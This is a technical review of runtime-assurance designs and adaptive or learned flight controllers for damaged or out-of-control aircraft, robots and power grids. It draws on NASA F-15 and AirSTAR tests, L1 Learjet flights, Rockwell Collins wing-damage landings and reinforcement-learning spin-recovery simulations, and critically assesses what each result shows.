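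In return, manufacturers can use software whose source code they have never seen, and improve the complex function after certification without repeating most of the certification work. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it tries an unsafe manoeuvre, the recovery function intervenes, and if that isn't enough, the pilot can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. The limiter on NASA's modified F-15 was a similar but milder precaution.

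### What changes when the order is reversed

An emergency-only learned controller lacks the two layers of protection that the learning autopilot has behind it. By the time it takes over, the crew and the ordinary automation have already failed, so nothing remains to correct its mistakes. It would also fit badly into F3269, which requires a recovery function to be as well assured as the other trusted parts. Learned controllers are usually treated as complex functions because nobody can provide that assurance. The scope of the 2017 edition, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, describes complex functions being used in "routine operations".

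Reversing the order also changes what happens when the recoverable set is wrong. In Simplex, the learned controller may act only inside the set, whereas an emergency-only controller should act only outside it, where the trusted controller can no longer recover. If cautious engineers compute a set that is too small, Simplex only loses some performance, but an emergency-only design puts the least-tested controller in charge in situations that the trusted one could have handled. For example, at top speed with a wall 0.35 metres ahead, the rover is outside its recoverable set, but braking would still stop it 15 centimetres short of the wall. A learned controller that took over there would be making a false takeover.

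These objections are close to decisive in cases of operator loss. If a pilot faints in an undamaged aircraft, the model of the aircraft is still accurate, so a simple verified controller can bring it down to breathable air, and there is little reason to use an unverified one.

### When the model is wrong

The reply concerns plant change. Engineers compute the recoverable set from a model of the intact machine, and damage can make that model wrong.

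Suppose the rover's brakes lose half their force. It now needs 0.4 metres to stop from top speed, but the decision module still uses a figure of 0.2 and may let it come within 0.41 metres of a wall before braking. The rover stops a centimetre short. If the brakes lose two-thirds of their force, it needs 0.6 metres and hits the wall at about 0.45 metres a second, more than half its top speed. This can happen even if the advanced controller does nothing wrong, because the two trusted parts, the decision module and the baseline controller, depend on the same model and fail together.

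Sha accepts this limitation. In *RSimplex* (2018), Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha write that Simplex handles software failures well, but that a physical failure can change the machine's behaviour so much that the original safety envelope no longer applies. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of ways to make such systems resilient, adds that Simplex does not address false sensor signals, and that adaptive logic is needed when the actuators, the devices that move the controls, are weakened.

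Recomputing the set after the damage would help, but according to *Real-time Trajectory Optimization of Impaired Aircraft based on Steady State Manoeuvres* (2024), the full methods need too much computation to run on board after a failure. Designers make do with local estimates, simplified models or databases of foreseen damage. They also can't use F3269's other remedy, forbidding operation where coverage is missing, because the damaged aircraft is already operating there.

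However, a recoverable set is specific to one controller, so another controller may still be able to recover from a state outside it. A rover that can no longer stop in time might be able to steer around the wall, but a controller that only brakes won't steer. A learned controller trained with weak brakes might, as might an adaptive one that had measured the weak braking. On United 232, controllers that used the elevators and ailerons no longer had any effect, but thrust still gave some control.

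A learned controller trained only on the intact machine would have the same wrong model as the other controllers. Some states are also unrecoverable with any controller. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) observes that designs that switch to a backup need a recoverable state and an effective controller. The reply therefore supports a backup with a different or updated model, and learning is only one way to get such a model.

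*Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which an adaptive controller returns a system to its safe set without knowing some of the coefficients in the system's equations. This took 0.53 seconds, well within a proven limit of 2.32 seconds. A naive controller with no margin for error returned the system to the safe set in 0.71 seconds but could not keep it there. The method assumes that the form of the equations is known, so the proof does not cover damage that changes their form.

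### Retraining, checked plans and robust backups

Several designs fall between the two positions. In traditional Simplex, the baseline controller stays in charge after a takeover. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex retrains the learned controller while the baseline controller drives, then gives control back. During retraining, the learned controller keeps producing commands, but they have no effect on the rover. A simulation works out what each command would have done, and the training penalises any that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set. Control returns when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which leaves a few steps before another takeover could be necessary.

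The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the learned controller by itself in 1,000 runs. After the retraining, the number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

Another of their experiments, on balancing a pendulum, suggests a risk in emergency-only designs. They trained some controllers with a safety system that replaced every unrecoverable command, and used the replacement as the training example. When these controllers ran alone, they produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests. Controllers penalized for their own bad commands produced none. A controller whose mistakes are always corrected during training may never learn to avoid them, and an emergency-only controller has to work without correction.

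Black-Box Simplex, by Mehmood and colleagues, is closer to emergency-only AI because its baseline controller can be unverified too. The baseline controller takes the advanced controller's next command and adds further commands, ending in something the machine can safely do forever. A car might stop at the roadside, and a group of aircraft might fly in circles that do not cross. The decision module simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if it is safe throughout. Otherwise it continues with the last sequence that passed, so a checked plan is always available, even if both controllers fail at once. In a simulation of F-16s, neural networks acting alone caused a collision. With the checks, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

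Jäger and colleagues use several verified backups and compute in advance the regions from which each can recover under different conditions. During operation, the decision module assembles the region that suits the current conditions and chooses a backup. This takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and about 4 milliseconds at worst. The method also worked on a physical robot that a learned controller was driving.

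To handle damage, Wang and colleagues' RSimplex adds a monitor that compares the machine's movements with those the model predicts for the same commands. If the difference passes a threshold, a robust backup takes over and adjusts its own commands to cancel part of the difference. The damaged machine then stays within a known distance of the path an ideal, undamaged one would follow, and the designers shrink the safety envelope by that distance.

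They tested this on a simulated aircraft's pitching motion. The monitor detected an injected physical failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of 5,000 runs. It missed a very rapid disturbance because its own filter had removed it, though the ordinary rule of switching at the edge of the envelope would still catch such a failure later.

Faulty software that sent random commands did not set off the monitor, because the aircraft still responded to those commands as the model predicted. A similar monitor could therefore help an emergency trigger distinguish the loss of the operator from a change in the plant, and select a different backup for each.

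*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) challenges the usual assumption that the backup is safe even when conditions differ greatly from its model. Its backup puts the latest sensor readings into a physical model and computes a new control rule whenever it takes over. In simulation, a four-legged robot had to cross rough ground with unexpected ice. The robot fell over with a standard runtime-assurance design and hit an obstacle with Neural Simplex, but completed the course with the new backup. In indoor tests, a real robot running the full system also withstood kicks, pushes and weights of about 4 pounds dropped on its back.

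The backup that coped with the ice was based on physics and had no learned components. It completed the journey safely on its own in 56 seconds, and adding a learned controller for normal operation cut the time to 45 seconds. The comparison favours recomputing the backup over replacing it with a neural network, but it gives only one outcome for each design.

### What each proof needs

Damage affects the assumptions behind these designs in different ways.

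| Design | What the proof or guarantee assumes | After damage |
|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | An accurate model, and a verified baseline controller and decision module | Holds only if the machine still behaves as modelled |
| Neural Simplex | The same, plus full knowledge of the machine's state | No better, and retraining on the old model would teach the controller to drive the intact machine |
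| Black-Box Simplex | An accurate model, a correct decision module and a safe plan to start with | The checks may approve plans that the damaged machine cannot follow |
| Jäger and colleagues' several backups | Conditions within ranges that the designers analysed | Holds if the damage stays within those ranges |
| RSimplex | Known limits on how far failures change the machine, a minimum time between failures, and working sensors and actuators | Holds within those limits |
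| Real-DRL | A limit on the mismatch between the physical model and the machine | Holds within the limit; beyond it, a further mechanism estimates the mismatch and tries to offset it |

All these assumptions can still hold after operator loss, provided that whatever disabled the operator did not also damage the computers and sensors. Black-Box Simplex is then a reasonable way to use a learned backup, for example when a landing is too complicated for a simple verified controller. The learned controller proposes a landing, and the decision module checks it against a model that is still correct.

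RSimplex goes furthest towards covering damage, but it excludes actuator failures, which is a serious gap for aircraft. United 232 had a total actuator failure when it lost the power to move any of its control surfaces. Designers cannot assume very wide limits on the damage either, because the wider the limits, the further the damaged machine may stray from its ideal path and the smaller the safety envelope becomes, possibly until none is left. Wang and colleagues also leave open what to do when damage changes the safety limits themselves, as it would if a cracked wing could no longer bear its normal load.

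Shared sensors are also a weakness, because corrupted camera images can make a safety filter fail along with the controller it checks (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026).

For damage within known limits, a robust backup should get emergency authority before a learned controller, because its designers have proofs that cover such damage. The learned controller should back it up in two situations. If the damage is within the limits but the aircraft has already left the safety envelope, the learned controller only has to bring it back inside and can then hand over to the robust backup. If the damage exceeds the limits, the envelope no longer applies, and the learned controller has to fly the aircraft all the way to the ground. The proofs don't cover that flight, so the case for attempting it has to rest on trials.

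## Flight tests with injected failures and real damage

NASA's modified F-15, the NF-15B, provided some of the best-documented flight trials of a controller meant to cope with unknown damage. Burken, Hanson and colleagues write in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that research on adaptive control began in the early 1950s and declined after the crash of an X-15, an experimental rocket plane. The NF-15B's neural network first learned in flight in 2006.

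### How the F-15's network learned

The network sat on top of a more conventional method called dynamic inversion, which works backwards from the motion the pilot wants to the control surface positions that should produce it. A simple model predicts the aircraft's angular acceleration as Ax + Bu, where x is its current motion and u is the positions of the control surfaces. A describes how the motion changes by itself, and B how the surfaces change it. To get a desired acceleration a, the flight computer solves for

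u = B⁻¹(a − Ax)

The flight computer gets the desired acceleration from its reference model, a model of an undamaged aircraft. In roll, for example, the aircraft should build up smoothly to a roll rate proportional to the stick's sideways movement. Ordinary feedback corrects for small errors in A and B. But if a control surface jams, B may be badly wrong, and the feedback may not be enough.

The neural network then added its own correction. It was a very simple network, whose output was the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Eighty times a second, it adjusted each weight W by the rule

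dW/dt = −G(e·b + L|e|W)

Here e is the error, b is the input that the weight multiplies, and G sets the speed of learning. The first term lowers the weight when e and b have the same sign and raises it when they have opposite signs. In both cases the network's output, W times b, moves against the error. The second term pulls the weight back towards zero and stops it from growing much beyond b/L in size.

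The network ignored small errors within ranges that the engineers called dead zones. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports that the engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with a healthy aircraft and set each dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors they saw.

The aircraft needed its limiter, which Bomben and colleagues call a floating limiter, because the network ran on a single research computer with no duplicate. The limiter had fixed outer limits, and any network command beyond them disconnected the system at once. A narrower window inside these limits drifted to stay centred on the network's command. The command could change at any speed within the window. A large, slow change, such as one to retrim a lopsided aircraft, moved the window along with it. A large, fast change reached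 the edge of the window, and the command could then move only as fast as the window drifted. If the command stayed at the edge too long, the system disconnected.

The limiter caused no needless disconnections in normal flying, but it disconnected the system a few times when the pilots flew aggressively. This would matter more in an emergency, because a pilot struggling with a damaged aircraft may well fly aggressively and so lose the network when it is needed.

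### The frozen tail

In the main test, the flight computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that give the F-15 most of its control in both pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching force, and it also rolled the aircraft because only the right stabilator was working. When a pilot pulled the stick back, the aircraft rolled faster than it pitched.

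Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the difficulty on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Ratings of 1 to 3 (Level 1) mean the aircraft is satisfactory as it is. Ratings of 4 to 6 (Level 2) mean the pilot can do the task adequately, but the aircraft's faults deserve fixing. Ratings of 7 to 9 (Level 3) mean the pilot cannot do the task adequately with tolerable effort, and at 9 the pilot must work intensely just to keep control. Each rating applies to one task, so the same aircraft might get a 2 for cruising and a 7 for close formation.

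These are the ratings for holding position precisely. The engineers froze the stabilator at its trim position or a few degrees away from it.

| Left stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
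| Frozen 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network brought no consistent improvement. Its best result was with pilot A and the 2-degree failure, where it cut the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30 per cent near the aircraft's natural pitching frequency. The pilot said the aircraft felt much more like a healthy one. But pilot B, who had given no rating worse than 4 with the network off, rated roll control at 7 in two of the three cases with it on. The cause was a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging.

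A harder task, aiming at a target aircraft in a 3g turn, also gave mixed results. Pilot A's rating for getting onto the target improved from 5 to 3 with the stabilator frozen at trim, but pilot B's rating for precise aiming in pitch worsened from 2.5 to 6 with it frozen 2 degrees from trim.

One reason for the disappointing comparison is that the pilots also adapted. Pilot A's first flight with the frozen stabilator was rated 5, with comments about a "real huge PIO tendency" (pilot-induced oscillation). A later flight with the same failure, still without the network, was rated 3. The pilots had learned, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled much of the unwanted roll. Bomben and colleagues had not expected the pilots to adapt so well, and suggested bringing in guest pilots who had not practised on milder failures first.

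NASA had planned to switch on the network next on that first flight, but a real failure in one of the aircraft's control channels forced the pilot to end the mission. The team therefore could not compare flying with and without the network while the pilot had little experience of the injected failure, which would have been the comparison closest to an emergency. An inexperienced pilot might have gained more from the network than a practised one, because his performance had more room to improve. An unexpected oscillation might equally have made things worse.

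The tests also differed from emergency-only authority because the network was already running when the failure began. In flights with the network, the crew selected the mode and the failure through a sequence of up to 14 switch and button presses, and the control room cleared and checked each one. The network still took time to learn. Pilot A noticed a marked improvement after about 30 seconds of formation flying, by which time the recorded weights had also changed. Before some of the aiming tests, the pilots pushed and pulled the stick to give the network errors to learn from. An emergency-only network would have to start learning in an aircraft that was already out of control, unless it had been learning in the background.

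The engineers also had to choose failures that the aircraft would survive if the system disconnected. They ruled out larger stabilator offsets because the return to normal control might have been too violent, and limited the tests to manoeuvres that should put no more than 70 per cent of the design load on the structure. Bomben and colleagues wanted an onboard model of these loads but found the existing ones too complex and unreliable. Loads matter because a controller that uses the remaining surfaces in unusual ways can break them. The F-15's aileron actuators give way before the structure does, but its stabilators can be damaged at their limits.

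### One weight and one dead zone

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes used a mathematical model of the aircraft to trace the rolling oscillation. They fixed the network's weights in the model at their values from the end of each flight task, then changed them one at a time.

The largest contributor by far was a weight called WQ4, which fed the aircraft's roll into the pitch network. A sideways push on the stick now made the aircraft pitch as well, and WQ4 reduced this pitching but also distorted the roll response. With WQ4 set to zero, the modelled aircraft rolled normally but pitched more when the pilot only wanted to roll.

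A weight in the roll network, WP1, could have solved the problem without this drawback. In the 4-degree failure, which pilot B rated 4 for roll, WP1 had grown enough to offset WQ4. In the 2-degree failure it had reached only −0.15. When the engineers set it to its limit of −0.50 in the model, the roll response returned to normal with no apparent downside.

The network had not done this itself because WP1's dead zone made it ignore small errors. Formation flying mostly needs pitch corrections, and the roll errors stayed below the threshold even while the aircraft was rocking from side to side. The engineers had chosen that threshold by observing a healthy aircraft, for which ignoring errors of that size was sensible. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but could also have made it learn from errors that did not matter.

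This kind of fault is hard to find before an emergency. The weight and the dead zone were each there for a good reason, and together they caused trouble only when certain failures occurred in a task that produced large pitch errors and small roll errors. Pilot A flew the same failures without a rolling oscillation. Bomben and colleagues report that the system needed a lot of tuning to work well across its range of speeds and altitudes, and write, "This contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure."

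### An unstable aircraft and a redesigned network

The network did better when the failure made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The NF-15B has canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which normally move with the angle of the oncoming air to keep the aircraft balanced. The engineers could bring the aircraft close to instability by scaling and reversing this movement.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* compares how close the aircraft came to instability with and without the network. At the most severe setting that the team flew both ways, the strength of the pitch feedback could fall by about 18 per cent without the network before the aircraft became unstable, and by about 44 per cent with it. The phase margin, the extra lag that the control loop can tolerate, rose from 17 to 46 degrees. These large improvements were measured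 from the aircraft's response, so they do not depend on a pilot's opinion.

But the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre that moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely as a result, but the stronger feedback reduced its stability margin at high frequencies and might eventually have made the structure vibrate. The network had no measurement of this margin and adjusted its weights solely to reduce the tracking error, so it would not have reacted to a shrinking margin until oscillations began.

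Burken and colleagues then redesigned the network. One problem was that it had used the feedback controller's output as an input, and that output came from the same error that drove the learning. As a result, e and b in the update rule nearly always had the same sign, so the weight kept moving in one direction and the corrections kept getting stronger. The network's commands also reached the flight computer 50 to 60 milliseconds late. Strong, late corrections cause oscillations, which produce more error and therefore more learning.

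The new version dropped this input and controlled yaw using the measured sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft slides sideways through the air. It had one dead zone for each axis instead of one for each input, it learned more slowly during aggressive manoeuvres, and its weights decayed slightly at every step. With the left stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll-rate error in a banking manoeuvre fell from about 14 degrees a second to 7. The average rating for precise formation flying was 3, compared with 4 for no network and 5 for the old one.

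The redesign is good evidence that engineers can repair an adaptive controller once they know what went wrong. It is weaker evidence that the controller can handle unknown damage, because the team had already studied how the first network mishandled this failure. Burken and colleagues also say that a definitive rating would need more data. A fairer test would have used a failure that played no part in the redesign.

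### Nine controllers on a model airliner

A small aircraft without a pilot on board allows harsher tests. NASA's AirSTAR project used a jet-powered, 5.5 per cent scale model of a twin-engined airliner that had a 6.8-foot wingspan and weighed 58 pounds at take-off. The designers scaled its weight and balance as well as its shape, so its motions matched those of a large airliner but happened about four times faster. A pilot flew it from a ground station with a synthetic view of the runway.

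In 2010, Cunningham, Cox and colleagues compared nine control laws on the same task in *A Piloted Evaluation of Damage Accommodating Flight Control*. The pilot started about 100 feet to one side of the approach path, made an S-turn and tried to pass through a target box with the wings level. For safety, the pilot flew the task about 1,000 feet up, above an imaginary runway.

NASA first tried freezing half of the elevator, the tail surface that controls pitch. This made precise turns harder under direct control, in which the stick moves the surfaces without sensor feedback. But every controller that used feedback compensated so well that the pilot could not tell when the failure began, so the researchers stopped using this failure to compare them.

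They replaced it with a loss of stability. Spare segments of the control surfaces moved in ways that pushed the aircraft further from level flight. This first cancelled its natural stability in pitch and resistance to rolling, then made it unstable. The remaining elevator also had only half its normal effect. In the table, "linear" controllers use fixed feedback. The robust one is a linear controller designed to tolerate a range of differences between the model and the aircraft.

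| Control law | Normal | Neutral stability | Unstable | Added delay that made it unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite adaptive | 4 | 4 | 7 | 65 ms |
| L1 adaptive | 3 | 5 | 7 | 105 ms |
| Derivative-free adaptive | 4 | 6 | 9 | 105 ms |
| Robust linear (H-infinity) | 3 | 5 | 10 | 185 ms |
| Linear with engine control | 5 | 7 | 10 | 110 ms |
| Linear optimal with integral feedback | 4 | 7 | 9 | 70 ms |
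| Linear optimal | 4 | 7 | 9 | 200 ms |
| Simple stability augmentation | 3 | 8 | 10 | more than 200 ms |
| Direct control | 4 | 10 | not flown | – |

The adaptive controllers did best overall, though the robust linear controller matched L1 until the aircraft became unstable and the pilot flying with the linear controller lost control. Ratings of 7 and 10 would both be unacceptable on an ordinary flight, but the difference is very important for an emergency system because the pilot is still in control at a 7.

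Even so, a 7 was not a good landing. The composite controller kept changing its response, and the pilot called the flight "a little bit of a wild ride". With L1, the aircraft rocked by about 50 degrees, and the pilot could control it but not well enough to get it into the box. Gregory, Xargay and colleagues describe this result as "a safe landing" in *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law*. The wings did come nearly level in the last few feet, but the runway was imaginary and the pilot's own account is more cautious.

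The last column of the table shows why a controller should not be judged on only one kind of problem. Engineers gradually added delay to the control signals until the aircraft began to swing out of control. The simple stability augmentation tolerated the most delay, but was rated 8 at neutral stability. The composite controller, which handled the loss of stability best, tolerated the least delay, 65 milliseconds on the model, or a little over a quarter of a second at full size. Real damage could reduce stability and slow the controls at the same time, but the tests did not combine the two.

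A single pilot flew all the tests, and flew most of the conditions only once. The weather also varied, but this does not seem to explain the advantage of the adaptive controllers. The linear optimal controller flew in very smooth air and still received ratings of 7 and 9, while the composite and L1 controllers flew in light turbulence. Cunningham and colleagues call the work an initial screening study, which seems right. The results support developing adaptive controllers further, but one flight per condition cannot show how often any of them would fail.

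### L1 and a learning controller on full-size jets

L1 control estimates the difference between the aircraft and its model very quickly, but passes the correction through a filter that removes rapid changes before they reach the control surfaces. The filter limits the controller's performance but helps it tolerate delay. When Gregory and colleagues let faster corrections through, the aircraft held its angle to the oncoming air more precisely, but the total delay it could tolerate fell from 146 to 116 milliseconds.

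They also flew the model beyond the stall, the point at which the wings start to lose lift. L1 could hold it steady at an angle of 18 degrees. When the pilot went further, to an angle where wind-tunnel data predicted a loss of control, the elevator and then the ailerons reached the ends of their travel, where no adaptation can help. The aircraft yawed and rolled out of control before recovering.

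In 2015, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew L1 on a piloted Learjet owned by the research company Calspan. The jet can imitate the handling of other aircraft by using feedback to its control surfaces. *Flight control breakthrough could lead to safer air travel* (Cation, 2015), a University of Illinois press release, reports ten flights with seven failure configurations, and eight touch-and-go landings with and without failures. *Learjet*, a page by the Advanced Controls Research Lab, which developed L1, gives a total of 16 configurations at various levels of severity.

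Cotting, Jeffrey and colleagues report in *Can I get L1 on?* (2016) that the controller gave consistent and safe handling across all the configurations, although it had no information about which failure the team had chosen and no system for detecting or identifying faults. The team chose some of these configurations because they tend to provoke pilot-induced oscillations, which makes the result more impressive after the F-15's problems. But the Learjet was structurally intact and carried safety pilots, and the tests covered only failures that its own control surfaces could imitate. Several co-authors had also developed L1.

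The press release goes further and calls L1 the only AirSTAR controller with a predictable response over the whole range of flight conditions. The claim rests partly on flights beyond the stall, where most of the other controllers were not flown. In the landing comparison, the composite controller did slightly better than L1 at neutral stability and equally well when the aircraft was unstable.

Naira Hovakimyan, who led the development of L1, wants airlines to use it as a backup that a pilot could turn on with one switch when the aircraft is in trouble. The controller would then have authority only in emergencies, and the pilot would decide when to give it. The Learjet results support this idea by showing a pilot and an adaptive controller working well together in a full-size aircraft. A test of the switch itself would instead have to measure how the aircraft behaves if the pilot turns on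 the controller several seconds into a loss of control, perhaps at a steep bank and with the stick hard over.

Systems Technology, Inc. describes another way to deal with oscillations. Its system reduces the effect of the pilot's stick movements when an oscillation is likely, and changes the force on the stick to warn the pilot that it is doing so. Three test pilots each made two flights with it on a Calspan Learjet. The tests included failures and also used an adaptive controller. The approach makes sense for the F-15's problem because that oscillation involved both the pilot and the network.

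A later experiment removed the pilot from the loop. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, flew a controller on a Cessna Citation II business jet that started with no model of the aircraft and no earlier training. It used reinforcement learning, but learned during the flight instead of in a simulator. The controller assumed that over a very short time

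change in motion ≈ F × (previous change in motion) + G × (change in controls)

and estimated F and G from sensor readings a thousand times a second. Twenty times a second, it updated an estimate of the future cost of tracking errors and control movements. It then chose the control change that should make this cost smallest.

Because the method learns from the real aircraft, it avoids a weakness of controllers trained in simulation. Konatala and colleagues report that it could follow pitch and roll commands and adapt to different aircraft configurations. But it controlled only one axis at a time, with the other controls held at trim, and it followed computer-generated commands that the engineers had chosen to limit changes in airspeed. A frozen stabilator like the F-15's couples pitch and roll. That coupling caused the most trouble on the F-15, and one-axis tests don't include it. A controller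 that starts with no knowledge also has to move the aircraft to learn how it responds, which is easier at a safe height in an undamaged jet.

### Landing with part of a wing

The F-15, AirSTAR and Learjet tests imitated damage on working aircraft. The US military research agency DARPA and its contractor, the avionics company Rockwell Collins, removed pieces of wing from an unpiloted scale model of an F/A-18 fighter. The model took off, flew and landed automatically.

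*Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft* (Gavrilets, 2008), a company presentation, describes the early flights. In April 2007 the aircraft dropped its right aileron and landed. In April 2008 it landed after losing 41 per cent of its right wing, and then landed on another flight after losing 60 per cent. *UAVs in damage tolerance flight tests from Rockwell Collins* (McHale, 2010) reports two more successes from a company briefing. In one, the aircraft lost 60 per cent of the wing and parts of the tail, and in the other it lost about 80 per cent of the wing.

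The 2008 percentages refer to area moment, which normally weights each part of the wing by its distance from the fuselage. Cutting off the outer 37 per cent of a rectangular wing, for example, would remove 60 per cent of its area moment. The area actually lost was therefore probably well below 60 per cent, although DARPA (2008) announced the "loss of the majority of the right wing". The damage was still severe, and area moment is a reasonable measure of how strongly it would tend to roll the aircraft. McHale does not say how the company measured the 80 per cent.

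The controller worked in two stages. For about the first second after the damage, it changed the attitude of the whole aircraft so that air flowing over the remaining wing, tail and fuselage produced the forces needed to regain control. It did this without diagnosing the damage. Dave Vos, who ran the programme at Rockwell Collins, compared this in Popular Science's *When Drones Go Rogue In Friendly Skies* (2010) to catching yourself when your leg buckles and worrying about the knee later.

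Over the next minute or so, an adaptive controller compared the aircraft's response with an undamaged aircraft's and adjusted the strength of the feedback. After the 60 per cent loss, it increased the feedback by 40 per cent, and the typical roll error fell from 4.1 degrees to 2.4. On the final approach, the aircraft stayed within about a foot of its planned height.

The most useful part of Gavrilets's presentation is a test in which the company briefly switched off the first stage while the wing was damaged. The aircraft banked to 90 degrees and lost height, so it is hard to argue that the original autopilot would have managed anyway, at least with that damage. A successful landing with nothing to compare it to would be much weaker evidence.

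A successful flight test with an adaptive controller does not show that only an adaptive controller could have flown the damaged aircraft. *Guidance and control of an airplane under severe structural damage* (2010) describes flight tests of a small Georgia Tech drone that used a conventional feedback controller, with settings that changed with airspeed, as well as adaptive methods. Human pilots have also landed damaged aircraft, including an Israeli pilot who, according to DARPA's announcement, landed an F-15 after it lost an entire wing in a collision.

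The public accounts of the F/A-18 flights also leave out the number of attempts and whether any ended in a crash. If the four landings with wing damage were the only attempts, and can be treated as independent trials of one unchanged system, they show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of failure is below about 53 per cent. If other attempts failed, that limit is too low.

In the company's simulations, with varying wind and turbulence, the aircraft survived every landing with 20 per cent damage but only 90 per cent of landings with 30 per cent damage. The real aircraft landed with much more damage than that. Perhaps the weather was calmer, the simulator was too pessimistic, or the team was lucky. It is hard to tell because Gavrilets gives neither the number of simulated landings nor results for heavier damage.

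Rockwell Collins later moved the software from the F/A-18 test model to the Shadow, a drone in service with the US Army. sUAS News (2011) reports that a Shadow landed safely after ejecting 20 inches of its wing in flight. However, as on the F/A-18 model, the autopilot was already flying the drone when the damage occurred, so it did not have to decide whether a pilot had failed or take over an aircraft that someone else was struggling to control.

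## Simulations of learned recovery in aircraft and grids

None of those flight tests put a trained neural network in charge of an aircraft that was already out of control. A simulator can run that test thousands of times at no risk, so most of the evidence on learned emergency controllers comes from simulation.

### Learning from practice emergencies

At each time step in reinforcement learning, a program receives the state, a list of measurements such as airspeed and rotation rates, and picks an action, such as a rudder angle. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. The rule for picking actions is called the policy, and it is usually a neural network. One run, from the start of an emergency to recovery, failure or a time limit, is an episode. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over an episode,

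r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Designers vary the emergencies so that the policy cannot memorise one. In their 2019 work on grids, Huang and colleagues placed a short circuit at one of three points, chosen at random, for 0, 0.05 or 0.08 seconds. The episodes with no fault teach the controller not to intervene when the grid is healthy.

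They also trained a controller for a generator brake, a large resistor that absorbs power to stop generators from speeding up and falling out of step. Without the brake, the small test grid could withstand a fault of at most 0.583 seconds, so they trained the controller on faults on both sides of that limit, from 0.581 to 0.585 seconds. With the trained controller, the grid stayed stable in all 220 test scenarios, which included faults at ten locations and faults lasting up to 0.7 seconds.

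### Stopping a flat spin

In a flat spin, an aircraft falls with its nose nearly level while rotating about a vertical axis. Both wings have stalled, one more than the other, and the elevator has little effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*, Sayyed, Konar and Sinha (2026) trained a policy to recover a simulated F-18 fighter from a flat spin. The aircraft spun for 30 seconds before the policy took over. It met the oncoming air at an angle of about 71 degrees and was yawing at 84 degrees a second. The policy set the elevator, ailerons and rudder a hundred times a second, with the throttle fixed.

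The reward had two phases. While the aircraft was rotating quickly, its main part was

−(p² + q² + r²) − 0.3(|pq| + |qr| + |pr|)

where p, q and r are the roll, pitch and yaw rates. The second term penalises rotation about two axes at once, because fast rotation about two axes drives rotation about the third. Once the rates fell below about 10 degrees a second, the reward favoured holding a target angle to the oncoming air of about 17 degrees. It also gave bonuses for keeping that angle, the sideslip and the bank within a degree of their targets. Leaving the permitted flight conditions cost 1,000 points.

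Training took 6,000 episodes of up to 200 simulated seconds each, or at most about two weeks of flight. The trained policy stopped the rotation and settled near the target angle. It began the recovery at about 8,500 feet and lost around 4,000 feet. Sayyed and colleagues compared it with a sliding-mode controller, a conventional robust method, and concluded that deep reinforcement learning "can match any highly tuned traditional controller". That claim goes well beyond their results, which cover recovery from a single spin and include no numerical comparison.

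The reward also left out altitude. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a hundred steps a second, a reward five seconds away is worth less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. The policy was therefore not directly trained to save height, although stopping the spin quickly usually does save it. A pilot who entered the same spin at 3,500 feet would need above all to save height. The policy also moved the control surfaces rapidly back and forth, because the reward did not penalise sudden changes.

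### Adding a conventional controller

Two of the same researchers tried to correct this behaviour by combining the two methods. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026), the conventional part merges the error e, its rate of change and its accumulated past into one number:

s = ė + λ₁e + λ₂∫e dt

If s stays at zero, the error shrinks toward zero. The sliding-mode controller pushes hard in whichever direction brings s back to zero, and designers can make the push stronger than any disturbance they expect. But the controller reacts only after an error has appeared.

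The hybrid sends the aircraft the learned command plus ζ times the sliding-mode command. ζ is 1 when any of the three controlled angles is more than about 3 degrees from its target, and 0 otherwise. A filter also limits the learned command. In a spin the errors start large, so both controllers act at first, and the learned one acts alone only near the end of the recovery.

Sayyed and Sinha prove that the aircraft approaches its targets if

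ζε > δ + d

ε is the constant part of the sliding-mode push, δ is a limit on the learned policy's error, and d is a limit on outside disturbances. When ζ is 0, the left side is 0, so the condition cannot hold. The proof therefore covers only the times when the conventional controller is on. Close to the targets, the case for safety depends on the researchers' observation that the policy's errors stayed small under the conditions used in training.

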